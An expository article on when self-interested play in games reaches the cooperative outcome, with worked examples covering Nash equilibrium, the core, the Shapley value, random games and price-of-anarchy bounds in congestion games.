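# When self-interested play in games reaches the cooperative outcome

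## What separates a cooperative game from a non-cooperative one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people, firms or states each make a choice and the result for each depends on all their choices. Non-cooperative game theory studies which combinations of choices would last when each individual player tries to do as well as possible for themselves. Cooperative game theory studies how much each group of players could obtain by acting together and how its members might divide it. The founding book is *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. John Nash, then a graduate student at Princeton, divided the field into these two branches a few years later.

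An analyst can often describe the same situation as either a cooperative or a non-cooperative game, and the two descriptions can lead to different outcomes. Players who look after only themselves sometimes reach exactly the outcome that a group with an enforceable contract would have reached, but sometimes they fall well short of it and everyone ends up worse off than they had to be.

### One situation described twice

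Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, give the example of a two-player *contribution game*. Each player can pay for one unit of a public good, meaning one that both enjoy no matter who paid. A unit costs its contributor 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player, and a second is worth a further 3 to each. If only one player contributes, that player gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the other gets 4. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If neither does, both get 0. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

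| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 contributes, player 1 gets 2 by contributing and 4 by holding back. If player 2 holds back, player 1 gets −1 by contributing and 0 by holding back. Player 1 does better by holding back in both cases, and the same is true for player 2. The game therefore has a single *Nash equilibrium*, a choice of strategy for every player such that no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. In this equilibrium, neither player contributes and both get 0. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because if player 2 contributes with probability *p*, player 1 still gets 1 + *p* more on average by holding back than by contributing.

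Each player pays the whole cost of a unit but receives only half of its benefit. The first unit brings the pair 4 + 4 = 8 and the second brings 3 + 3 = 6, so both are worth buying at 5 each. But the buyer gets only 4 from the first or 3 from the second, which is less than the 5 it costs.

This is the pattern of the prisoner's dilemma. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a Nobel seminar, credit the dilemma to Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, who made it up in the spring of 1950 for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. Nash (1951) also includes one among the six toy examples in *Non-Cooperative Games*. In his version, both players get 1 if they stick to their first strategy and −1 if both abandon it, but a player who abandons it alone gets 10 while the other loses 10. In the only equilibrium, both abandon it and get −1 each.

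The equilibrium of the contribution game, in which nobody contributes, falls short by two standards. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no other outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The equilibrium is not Pareto efficient, because both players prefer the (2, 2) they get when both contribute. The *joint optimum* is the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs, and it serves as the social optimum wherever adding payoffs makes sense. Here it is both contributing, with a sum of 4. The joint optimum is the more demanding standard. When only one player contributes, the payoffs of −1 and 4 sum to only 3, but the outcome is still Pareto efficient because every other outcome leaves the free rider worse off.

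If the two players sign a contract that a court will uphold, they have a *binding agreement*, meaning that something outside the game enforces it and neither player can break it. A *self-enforcing agreement*, by contrast, is one that each party keeps because doing so is in its own interest. A mutual promise to contribute is not self-enforcing here, because each player would gain 2 by breaking it while the other kept it.

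The contract might also include *side payments*, transfers from one player to the other. If payoff passes between them one for one, as money does, the game has *transferable utility*, and only outcomes with the full total of 4 remain efficient. The lopsided outcome, where the free rider has 4 and the contributor has −1, is then no longer efficient. If both contribute instead and the player who had −1 pays the other 2.5, they end up with −0.5 and 4.5, so both gain.

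The cooperative description replaces the table with a much shorter list. A *coalition* is any group of players who can coordinate their choices, and by convention a single player counts as one. The *characteristic function* lists the total payoff each coalition can secure. The pair can secure 4. What one player gets depends on the other, so a common measure of what a player can secure alone is the *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. If player 2 contributes, player 1 can get 4. If player 2 holds back, player 1 does best by holding back too, and gets 0. Player 1's minimax payoff is therefore 0. (The other usual ways to compute what a coalition can secure also give 0 here, though the methods disagree in other games.) The cooperative game then consists of three numbers: *v*(1) = 0, *v*(2) = 0 and *v*(1, 2) = 4.

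The players still have to divide the 4. Cooperative theory has many ways to do this, called *solution concepts*, and two of them matter most. The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by acting alone. A player with a negative share would walk away and take 0, and the pair together would reject any division that shared out less than 4. The core is therefore every split of 4 in which neither share is negative, from (4, 0) through (2, 2) to (0, 4). The *Shapley value* is a single division that gives each player their average marginal contribution over all orders of joining. If player 1 joins first, player 1 adds 0 and player 2 then adds 4. If player 2 joins first, these contributions are reversed. Each player averages 2, so the Shapley value is (2, 2).

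Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, treats the core mainly as a prediction of what happens when groups can form freely, and the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation, based on the principle that those who add more should receive more. The core can be empty and so give no prediction. This happens in Serrano's example, where three players decide by majority and any two of them, or all three together, can secure 1. A division is in the core only if every pair receives at least 1 in total. Adding up the three pairs counts each player twice, so the three shares would have to sum to at least 1.5, but only 1 is available. The Shapley value still exists and, by symmetry, gives each player a third, but any two players could reject that division and take half each.

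### Do agreements bind?

Cooperative and non-cooperative games are usually distinguished by whether agreements can be enforced. Von Neumann and Morgenstern ended up with two theories because their satisfying theory covered only two players with exactly opposed interests. For other games, the economist Eric van Damme told the seminar of Kuhn and colleagues, they saw no way to avoid agreements made outside the game, and they simply assumed that the parties would respect them.

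In Nash's definition of a non-cooperative game, each participant acts independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others." A cooperative game also has players, strategies and payoffs, but the players can talk and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. Nash thought it unnecessary to assume that utility is transferable, or even that one player's payoff is comparable with another's. He regarded non-cooperative games as more basic, and proposed to study cooperative games by modelling the negotiation as a larger non-cooperative game.

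John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 economics prize with Nash and Reinhard Selten, restated the distinction at the same seminar. In a cooperative game, players can commit themselves fully to a strategy by making enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, which they can't do in a non-cooperative game. Harsanyi dropped Nash's ban on communication as needlessly restrictive. He argued that talking wouldn't really help players reach a cooperative outcome if they couldn't make enforceable agreements.

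That is right about the contribution game, where holding back is best whatever anyone has said, but it seems too strong in general. Consider a joint project that pays 2 to each player if both contribute and nothing to anyone otherwise (this is Nash's sixth example with the payoffs doubled). Both contributing is an equilibrium. So is neither contributing, since a player who contributes alone gets nothing for it. If the players can talk, they can agree to contribute, and once they expect each other to do so, neither has a reason to back out, so the agreement doesn't need a court to enforce it. Enforcement adds the power to hold players to an outcome that is *not* an equilibrium.

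The other half of Harsanyi's definition is the irrevocable threat. Van Damme illustrated it by taking another of Nash's examples and letting player 1 move first, with player 2 seeing the move. Each player picks A or B. If both pick A, players 1 and 2 get 1 and 2 respectively, and if both pick B, they get 2 and 1. If player 1 picks A and player 2 picks B, they get −1 and −4, and in the opposite mismatch they get −4 and −1. Player 2 would like both to pick A, and threatens to pick A whatever player 1 does. If player 1 believes this, picking A is the best reply, and the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat works only if player 1 doesn't test it. If player 1 picks B anyway, player 2 gets −1 by carrying out the threat and 1 by giving in, and so gives in.

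Selten's remedy was the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history, so that threats are credible. In van Damme's example, the only subgame-perfect outcome is the one where both players pick B. A player who could commit irrevocably to the threat, as Harsanyi's cooperative players can, would get 2 instead of 1. So the power to commit can matter even when the total stays the same, because it changes each player's share.

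*Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Chan, 2024) gives a version of the enforcement account. Chan defines a cooperative game as a strategic game in which players can sign binding agreements at no cost, with contract law as the natural enforcer. Non-cooperative players have to rely on their own credible threats. The characteristic function then summarises the underlying strategic game. To compute it, Chan merges the members of each coalition into a single player who maximises their combined payoff, solves the resulting game, and records what each coalition gets. In the contribution game, two separate players get 0 each, while the merged player produces both units and gets 4, the same three numbers as before. The procedure requires each merged game to have one solution, or several with identical payoffs. Chan also proves a converse, that any characteristic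 function in which two coalitions never lose by merging can be derived in this way from some strategic game, with Nash equilibrium as the solution.

### Or is it a matter of detail?

The economist Roberto Serrano finds none of this satisfactory as a definition. In *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (2004), he argues that cooperative theory is best understood as the theory that takes coalitions and the payoffs feasible for each as its primitives. On this view, the two branches differ in how much of the situation the analyst models.

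The fullest description of a game is a game tree (the *extensive form*), which gives the order of moves and what each player knows at each point. The *strategic form* leaves out the timing and keeps only each player's possible strategies and the payoffs they lead to, as in the table for the contribution game. More abstract descriptions leave out strategies too and list only what each coalition can get. This may depend on how the outsiders group themselves, in which case the list is a *partition function*. If the analyst assumes that it doesn't, the list is simply a characteristic function. Non-cooperative theory uses the first two descriptions and cooperative theory the last two, which treat a coalition as a "black box" with a known output but no account of the arrangements inside.

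In the joint project above, as in the contribution game, a lone player can secure 0 by the minimax measure and the pair can secure 4. The two games therefore have the same characteristic function, core and Shapley value. But both players contributing is an equilibrium only in the joint project. The characteristic function leaves out the temptation to free-ride, which decides whether self-interested players will reach the total of 4.

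In return, the analyst gets robust conclusions, which don't depend on details such as who speaks first or how long an offer stays open. As Serrano noted in the 2007 article, non-cooperative predictions can be highly sensitive to such details. Robustness is a serious advantage in studying real negotiations, because outsiders seldom know these details.

In the 2004 survey, Serrano objects to defining the field by enforcement for two reasons. First, cooperative theory only identifies or recommends payoffs and does not cover how to impose them. Second, non-cooperative theory also needs an enforcer. When both prisoners in the dilemma defect, something has to ensure that a particular outcome follows. All of mainstream economics likewise presumes a legal system that protects property and upholds contracts.

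The second objection is less damaging than it looks. Somebody must make sure that a player who orders a unit of the public good pays the 5, but this only enforces the consequences of a choice, which both branches of game theory assume. A binding agreement to contribute restricts the choice itself. The two prisoners defect because no such agreement binds them.

Jackson and Wilkie's work is a harder case for the enforcement account. Their players make legally enforceable offers of payment before the contribution game begins, so agreements of a kind do bind. Yet the analysis is non-cooperative because each player chooses offers in their own interest, and what they then play must be an equilibrium given those offers. Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, observes more generally that non-cooperative models also use binding agreements, and welcomes the blurring of the border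 between the two kinds of game. A dictionary entry, *Non-Cooperative Game* (2005), allows for such cases by ruling out only enforceable contracts "outside of those specifically modeled in the game." If the contract is itself a move a player can choose, the game is still non-cooperative.

With that repair, the two accounts are fairly compatible. The introduction to *Cooperation*, a collection of surveys, says that the classical cooperative approach both assumes that binding agreements are possible and abstracts from the bargaining that produces them. The first feature justifies the second, because if a group can bind itself to any joint plan, an analyst can work out what the group can obtain without checking whether each member would stick to the plan. Serrano's version better describes what cooperative theorists write down. But enforcement matters more for the question of when self-interest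 reaches the cooperative outcome, because non-cooperative players lack it.

Fairness is a worse candidate for the dividing line. It plays a part in some solutions, such as the Shapley value, which treats players in identical positions identically. But Serrano points out that the core has nothing to do with fairness. It describes potential conflict among coalitions, and many of its divisions are hard to call fair. In the contribution game, for example, the core includes (4, 0), which the players reach when both contribute and player 2 then hands over the entire gain of 2. This division is in the core because player 2 could not do better alone.

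The names of the two branches mislead in a similar way. Players in a non-cooperative game can work together, but their cooperation has to be self-enforcing. The two players in the joint project cooperate in a non-cooperative game, and some of the best-known explanations of cooperation, those that rely on repeated dealings, belong to non-cooperative theory. Players in a cooperative game may be fully strategic. They join coalitions for their own gain, and rival coalitions may compete. For this reason, some theorists, including Robert Aumann, would rather call cooperative game theory "coalitional".

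### Four tests of coincidence

To say that self-interested play "reaches the cooperative outcome" can mean several things. For a given equilibrium there are four tests:

1. The equilibrium is Pareto efficient.
2. It is the joint optimum.
3. It gives the division that a cooperative solution, such as the core or the Shapley value, selects.
4. No coalition gains by deviating, that is, no group of players can change their strategies together and all do better.

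The equilibrium of the contribution game fails all four tests. Both players prefer another outcome, the total is 0 when it could be 4, no cooperative solution divides up a total of 0, and the pair would gain 2 each by switching together. Other games give mixed results. A joint optimum is always Pareto efficient, because any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the sum, but a Pareto-efficient outcome need not be a joint optimum. Suppose two players get (2, 2) if both go left, (1, 5) if both go right, and nothing if they go different ways. Both going left is an efficient equilibrium, and the pair will not switch together because player 1 would lose. It therefore passes the first and fourth tests, but it fails the second because its total is 4 when 6 is possible. Side payments would change this result, because player 2 could offer player 1 a transfer of 2 to go right, and both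 would end up with 3.

The result of the third test depends on which cooperative solution is used. An equilibrium that split the 4 of the contribution game as 3 and 1 would agree with the core but not with the Shapley value. The fourth test becomes much harder to pass with three or more players, because two players can now act together against a third. When three players divide 1 by majority, every division of the full amount is efficient and has the largest possible total, but there are always two players who could do better by themselves.

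It is also ambiguous how many equilibria have to pass the tests. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but many games have more than one. The contribution game has only one, so the ambiguity doesn't matter there. The joint project has two. The one in which both players contribute passes all four tests, and the one in which neither contributes fails all four. So it is true of the project that some equilibrium passes, but false that every equilibrium does.

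The answer can also depend on which equilibria we count. Selten proposed the *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, a refinement stricter than subgame perfection, which requires an equilibrium to survive the possibility of small mistakes. If there is even a slight chance that the other player will contribute to the project by accident, contributing is strictly better than holding back, so this refinement rules out the bad equilibrium. Every remaining equilibrium of the project reaches the cooperative outcome. No refinement can help in the contribution game, because it has no good equilibrium to select.

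The weaker claim, that some equilibrium reaches the cooperative outcome, means that players who have agreed on that outcome can keep to it without a court to enforce the agreement. It doesn't establish how they would get there, and players stuck in a bad equilibrium may have no reason to change strategy individually. The stronger claim, that every equilibrium reaches the cooperative outcome, means that players get there whichever equilibrium they play.

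## How often does one-shot self-interest reach the joint optimum, and how much is lost when it does not?

Each player in the contribution game has only two options, but many real choices are matters of degree, such as how much water to pump from a shared well. In games with such choices, an equilibrium is almost never Pareto efficient, and so almost never the joint optimum, unless some player is already at the limit of what they can choose.

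### Choices of degree

Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, studied games in which payoffs vary smoothly with the players' choices and each player picks a point from a set with corners, or *vertices*. An interval has two vertices, its ends, and a triangle has three. Dubey proved that almost all such games have a finite number of equilibria, and that in any efficient equilibrium at least one player is at a vertex. "Almost all" means that the theorem's conclusion holds for typical games and still holds after any small enough change in their payoffs, and that an arbitrarily small change can turn any exceptional game into a typical one.

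Suppose two neighbours each decide how much work *x* to put into a shared drain, anywhere from 0 to 2. The work is worth *x* − *x*² to the neighbour who does it, after subtracting the effort, and *x* to the other. Each neighbour's own payoff peaks at *x* = 1/2, so in equilibrium both choose 1/2 and get 3/4. The joint optimum is *x* = 1, where each gets 1. Even if both raise their work only to 0.6, each loses 0.01 from their own change but gains 0.1 from the other's, and so gets 0.84. This happens because the slope of a player's own payoff is zero at its peak, so a small change in what they do barely lowers it. The slope of the other player's payoff with respect to the same change would be zero there only by coincidence. If it is positive, the player can help by doing slightly more, and if it is negative, by doing slightly less. When both take a small step in the helpful direction, both gain.

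With more players, a joint change in strategies must raise everyone's payoff at once to count as an improvement. Dubey proves by counting equations that such a change typically exists. When no player is at the edge of their strategy set, the equilibrium conditions give as many equations as unknowns, so the equilibria are typically isolated points. For one of these points to be efficient, the directions in which the players' payoffs rise fastest must also be linearly dependent, because otherwise some joint change would raise every payoff. This adds at least one more equation, which an equilibrium would satisfy only by coincidence.

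Dubey illustrates the theorem with a game in which two players together choose a point in a square. Player 1 chooses its horizontal position and player 2 its vertical position, each a number in [0, 1]. Each player has a target and loses the square of the distance between the chosen point and that target. With targets of (0.2, 0.8) for player 1 and (0.6, 0.4) for player 2, player 1 picks 0.2 whatever player 2 does, because player 1 can affect only the horizontal distance. Player 2 likewise picks 0.4. Each player loses 0.16 at the resulting point, (0.2, 0.4), but would lose only 0.08 at (0.4, 0.6), halfway between the targets. The efficient points are those on the line segment joining the two targets, and the equilibrium is on that segment only if the targets share a coordinate.

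This game does have efficient equilibria that survive small changes, but only when at least one player chooses an endpoint of their range. If both targets move left out of the square, to (−0.5, 0.8) and (−0.3, 0.4), both players want the horizontal position as low as possible, so player 1's choice of 0 is best for both. Player 2 still picks 0.4, and player 1 can gain only at player 2's expense. An equilibrium with an endpoint choice can still be inefficient. If player 2's target goes back to (0.6, 0.4), player 1 still chooses 0 and the equilibrium is still (0, 0.4), but both players would prefer (0.1, 0.6).

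The theorem also covers finite games in which players may randomise, because they then choose from a continuous range of probabilities. The vertices are the pure strategies, which put all the probability on one action. So in almost all finite games, an equilibrium in which everybody randomises is inefficient. In the earlier game, two players get (2, 2) if both go left, (1, 5) if both go right and nothing otherwise. Besides its two pure equilibria, it has one in which player 1 goes left with probability 5/7 and player 2 with probability 1/3. Their expected payoffs are then about 0.67 and 1.43, so both would prefer either pure equilibrium. Games of pure conflict, such as matching pennies, are exceptions because no outcome is better for both players than the equilibrium in which they randomise, but a slight change to the payoffs is enough to remove the exact conflict.

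At a pure equilibrium, by contrast, the slope of a player's payoff in their own strategy need not be zero, so a small step away can appreciably lower their payoff. Whether a small joint step helps depends on whether each player gains more from the other's change than they lose from their own. In the contribution game, a lone contributor gets −1 and the other player gets 4. If both players start to contribute with some small probability, they will seldom do so at the same time, so each loses about 1 times that probability through their own change and gains about 4 times it through the other's. The equilibrium where neither contributes is therefore inefficient. In the joint project, where the players get 2 each if both contribute and nothing otherwise, a small step away from both contributing hurts both. Dubey's theorem is compatible with either case, so it leaves open how often self-interest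 succeeds in finite games.

### Games with random payoffs

One way to answer this question is to draw the payoffs at random. Taylor (2010), in *How Often Should One Cooperate?*, works through such a model by J. E. Cohen. Each player has a fixed number of actions. For every combination of actions, each player's payoff is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. The players see all the payoffs and then choose simultaneously.

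*A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* (Frey and Atkisson, 2020) reports that three quarters of games with two players and two actions each have exactly one pure equilibrium, an eighth have two and an eighth have none. In games with none, both players randomise in the only equilibrium, which by Dubey's theorem is almost never efficient.

When a pure equilibrium exists, it is usually efficient, at least compared with the other pure outcomes. In a two-by-two table, only the diagonally opposite cell could be better for both players, since each of the other two cells is worse for the player who would have to deviate to reach it. Each player's equilibrium payoff is the larger of two random draws, and their payoff in the opposite cell is a third, independent draw, which exceeds both with probability 1/3. The opposite cell is therefore better for both players with probability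 1/9, so the equilibrium is efficient in 8/9 of cases.

Adding actions creates more cells that could be better for both players than the equilibrium, but makes each one less likely to be better. With *m* actions each, (*m* − 1)² cells lie in a different row and column from the equilibrium, and each is better for both players with probability 1/(*m* + 1)². The expected number of better cells is therefore always below one. By Taylor's formula, the chance that the equilibrium of a two-player game is efficient falls to about 80% with three actions each and levels off near 60% as the number of actions grows. For any fixed number of players, the chance never drops below 1/*e*, or about 37%, however many actions they have.

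If payoffs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the outcome with the largest total payoff is an equilibrium in about 61% of two-by-two games. Cohen simulated two-player games in which both players had the same small number of actions, and found that the chance of an equilibrium, pure or mixed, reaching the largest possible total fell quickly as actions were added. Self-interested play still lost nothing in an appreciable share of the games. As the number of actions grew, the gain from cooperating shrank relative to the best equilibrium and rose steeply relative to the worst. So as actions are added, a contract offers less to players who can coordinate on a good equilibrium and much more to players who can't.

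The two standards diverge as players are added. Taylor notes that if everyone has the same number of actions, the chance that a pure equilibrium is Pareto efficient tends to 1 as the number of players grows. This is mostly because Pareto efficiency becomes easy to satisfy. With a hundred players, a change counts as an improvement only if it suits all of them, and hardly any change does when payoffs are independent. A pure equilibrium also becomes less likely to exist. In *Pure ε-equilibrium in random games*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2025) cite the known probability for many players, about 63%, but show that approximate equilibria are much more common. For any margin ε above zero, a random game with enough players almost certainly has a pure outcome from which nobody can gain more than ε by changing only their own action. Their theorem concerns stability, so such an outcome can still be poor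 for the group.

The best case is a game in which every player ranks the same outcome first. That outcome is always both an equilibrium and the joint optimum. Frey and Atkisson call these games "win–win" and calculate how common they are among games in which each player has two actions and ranks all the outcomes without ties. Each other player has the same favourite as player 1 with probability 1/2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of players and 2ⁿ the number of outcomes. With two players, one game in four is therefore win–win (36 out of 144). With six players, all five others must share player 1's favourite, so the proportion is (1/64)⁵, less than one in a billion.

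These frequencies are a weak guide to the games people actually play. In a random game, an action's effect on the player who takes it is unrelated to its effect on others. In a public-goods problem, a fishery or a traffic jam, the effects on others run consistently in one direction, which causes the inefficiency. Taylor's figures show how much the assumption of independence matters. In two-player games of pure conflict, every pure equilibrium is efficient. If the two players' payoffs are always identical and each has *m* actions, the chance that a pure equilibrium is efficient is only (2*m* − 1)/*m*², which is 75% with two actions each and 19% with ten. Players with the same interests do worse because they have more equilibria to get stuck in. With ten actions each, there are about 5.3 equilibria on average, and only one of them gives the highest payoff.

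People also have some say in which games they play. Frey and Atkisson simulated two selfish players who could change their game one small step at a time. The player who had done better in the first game chose the changes, looking for a game with a single pure equilibrium that gave that player their favourite outcome. These searches could end in 54 of the 144 games, and half of those were win–win, twice the share among all 144. Games that are good for one player in this way are often good for both. The effect quickly disappears as the number of players grows.

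### The price of anarchy

Counting how often self-interested play misses the joint optimum gives a 1% loss the same weight as a total loss. To measure the size of the loss, computer scientists borrowed a method from the study of algorithms, as Hartline (2026) recounts in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*. They judge a procedure by the worst ratio between its performance and the best possible performance in the same situation. For equilibria, this ratio is called the *price of anarchy*, and it equals the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any outcome. A price of anarchy of 1 means that every equilibrium is a joint optimum. For a class of games, the price of anarchy is the highest ratio of any game in the class.

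The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. One unit of traffic, made up of a very large number of drivers, travels between two towns by one of two roads. The first road takes a time equal to the fraction *x* of drivers on it. The second always takes 1. The first road is never slower than the second, so in equilibrium everybody takes it, and the total travel time is 1. If a planner sends a fraction *x* down the first road and the rest down the second, the total is *x*·*x* + (1 − *x*), which is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. Half the drivers could save time for the other half by switching to the second road, and their own trips would take no longer, but no driver gains by switching.

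When travel times are linear in traffic, no network has a ratio higher than this one's 4/3, however many roads and junctions it has. With nonlinear travel times, the ratio can be higher. If the first road takes *x*¹⁰, so that it clogs suddenly as it nears capacity, the equilibrium total is still 1 but the optimum falls to about 0.28, and the ratio is 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the curve gets steeper.

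Tim Roughgarden found a condition, called *smoothness*, that yields many such bounds by the same argument. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) restate it in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*. For any two outcomes *a* and *a*′, with total costs *L*(*a*) and *L*(*a*′), consider the cost each player would incur by switching to their action in *a*′ while everyone else keeps their action in *a*. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if these costs always add up to at most λ*L*(*a*′) + μ*L*(*a*).

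Let *a* be an equilibrium and *a*′ the joint optimum. No player can lower their cost by switching alone to their action in *a*′, so *L*(*a*) is at most the sum of the costs each player would have after making that switch alone. By smoothness, that sum is at most λ*L*(*a*′) + μ*L*(*a*). Therefore (1 − μ)*L*(*a*) ≤ λ*L*(*a*′), and if μ is less than 1, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

For roads, suppose a road's travel time equals its traffic, which is *x* in equilibrium and *y* at the optimum. (The same argument works for other linear travel times.) A single driver has a negligible effect on traffic, so each of the *y* drivers who use the road at the optimum would spend time *x* on it if they alone switched to it, for a total of *xy*. Because (*y* − *x*/2)² cannot be negative, *xy* ≤ *y*² + *x*²/4. Adding this up over all roads gives smoothness with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the bound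 is 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3.

If there are only a few players, each one adds noticeably to the congestion, and a player who switches to a road with *x* users raises the number there to *x* + 1. For whole numbers *x* and *y*, *y*(*x* + 1) ≤ (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*x*², so the bound becomes (5/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

Three players are enough to reach it. Each has a main road and a side road of their own, and each road costs every user an amount equal to its number of users. A player can use their own two roads. Alternatively, they can use both of the other players' main roads plus the side road of the next player round the circle. If everybody uses their own roads, each pays 1 + 1 = 2. If everybody takes the alternative, each main road has two users and each side road has one, so each player pays 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A player who went back alone would be the third user of their own main road and the second user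 of their own side road, and would again pay 5. So nobody gains by going back, and the ratio is 5/2. (Everybody using their own roads is also an equilibrium, which means that the *price of stability*, the same ratio for the best equilibrium, is 1.)

A smoothness bound applies to Nash equilibrium and to weaker kinds of equilibrium, including those in which the players' random choices are correlated. It applies to all of them because its derivation requires only that players would not gain on average by switching to their part in the optimum.

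No such bound exists for the contribution game. Its players receive payoffs, so the natural ratio is the optimal total over the equilibrium total, which is 4 to 0. In a smooth game of payoffs, the amounts players would get by each switching alone to their part in the optimum must add up to at least a positive fraction of the optimal total, minus a multiple of the current total. The contribution game is not smooth, because at its equilibrium the current total is 0 and each player who switches alone gets −1. In a congestion game, by contrast, a driver who takes the road a planner would have chosen gets most of the benefit whether or not anyone else does the same.

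If both players receive an extra 10 whatever happens, their incentives stay the same, but the totals become 24 and 20, and the ratio drops from infinity to 1.2. Hartline notes that economists commonly object to ratios for this reason, and replies that in auctions and trade zero has a natural meaning, since it is what people have if nothing is sold. The contribution game also has a natural zero, the situation in which nobody has bought anything, so 4 to 0 is a fair description. The difference between the totals is 4 with or without the extra 10, but it grows in proportion to the stakes, so no single bound on it can hold for games of every size.

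### How much the worst case predicts

Drivers don't time their routes to the second, and most would accept a slightly slower one. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, ask what happens if each driver accepts any route that takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest. Suppose ten copies of Pigou's pair of roads are placed one after another. In exact equilibrium, everybody takes the first road at each stage, for a total time of 10. If each driver instead takes the slow road exactly once, with a tenth of them doing so at each stage, every first road carries nine tenths of the traffic and takes 0.9, while the slow road still takes 1. Everybody's route then takes 9.1, which is about 1% longer than the fastest available route, at 9, but 9% shorter than in exact equilibrium.

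In general, for small ε and linear travel times, the total can move by a fraction of about √ε in either direction, so a tolerance of 1% can change the total by roughly 10%. Networks without criss-crossing links (*series-parallel* networks, which include the ten pairs of roads) are less sensitive to this tolerance. Their possible saving is about ε times the number of roads on the longest route, and their possible increase is only ε. The price of anarchy does not reflect this difference, because it is 4/3 for both kinds of network. Since a small tolerance can produce a much larger saving, a navigation app might get much of the benefit of central planning with very little sacrifice from each driver.

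Hill and colleagues prove that in any congestion game with the highest possible price of anarchy, every player is indifferent between their equilibrium action and their action in the optimum. This is true of the three players above, who each have a cost of 5 either way. Hill and colleagues extend the result to games with tolls and conclude that the worst equilibria are probably rare and easy to avoid.

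Their mathematics supports this conclusion only for a ratio of exactly 5/2, since a game can come close to that without fine-tuning. Suppose the extra costs players would each face by switching alone to their part in the optimum add up to *S* times the total equilibrium cost. The smoothness argument then shows that the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ + *S*). This bound shrinks as *S* grows, so equilibria that players strongly prefer to stay in can't be very inefficient. But a slight preference changes little. If each side road costs 1.1 per user instead of 1, the three players pay a total of 5.1 in the bad equilibrium, and their costs from switching back alone would add up to 5.2. Every player now strictly prefers to stay, but the ratio is still 5.1 ÷ 2.1, or about 2.43, which is the most the formula allows.

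Indifference matters more in a game where players build a network, each paying a fixed price per link they buy plus the number of steps to the player farthest away. *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game is not constant* (Schlegel, 2026) presents a proof, found by OpenAI's GPT Astra model, that no constant bounds the price of anarchy when the link price is exactly 1. A star is a low-cost network in which everyone is at most two steps from everyone else. The bad equilibria are networks with long distances, in which some players buy two links each and the rest buy none. A player who bought none could get one step closer to the farthest player by buying a link, but the link costs exactly what the step saves. At any lower price, the player would gain by buying it, so these networks would no longer be equilibria. It is still unknown which other prices allow unbounded losses.

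A ratio that is not constant can still grow very slowly. In Schlegel's construction, the smallest network has 59,280 players and about 3.3 times the cost of a star. The next has about 120 million players and about 6 times the cost of a star.

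## In which games do private and joint interests already point the same way?

Congestion games have bounds like 4/3 and 5/2 because of the form of their cost functions. In some other classes of game, the structure ensures that at least one equilibrium, and sometimes every equilibrium, has no efficiency loss.

### Pure conflict

In a *zero-sum game*, the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever they do, so every outcome is Pareto efficient and has the largest possible total. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. A contract could only settle who wins, so the loser would have no reason to sign it.

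In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium also gives the division that cooperative theory selects. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the players' minimax payoffs in a finite game of this kind add up to zero if both may randomise. Neither player gets less than their minimax payoff in equilibrium, and the equilibrium payoffs also add up to zero, so each player gets exactly their minimax payoff. This division is the only one in the core, and it equals the Shapley value. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game therefore passes all four tests, and the players would gain nothing from an agreement.

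A third player changes this. Suppose three players each name one of the other two, and whenever two name each other, the third pays each of them 1. If everyone names at random, no one can gain by changing their choice alone, and each player averages 0. The outcome is efficient because the total is always zero. But any two players could agree to name each other and get 1 each, so the equilibrium fails the coalition test. The core is empty because every pair can secure 2, while the three together have 0 to divide.

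Real conflicts are seldom exactly zero-sum. In a lawsuit over a fixed sum, for example, both sides pay legal fees, so both could gain by settling.

### Common interests

*Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) defines a game as having *common interests* if one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. As in the win–win games of the last section, the outcome with these payoffs is both an equilibrium and the joint optimum. It is also in the core, since neither player could do better by leaving. But its payoffs need not match the Shapley value. If a project pays 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2 when both contribute, and nothing otherwise, the Shapley value is (2, 2).

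A game can have worse equilibria as well as the best one. The usual example is the *stag hunt*, which goes back to a story by Rousseau. Two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium that passes all four tests, but both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and it fails all four.

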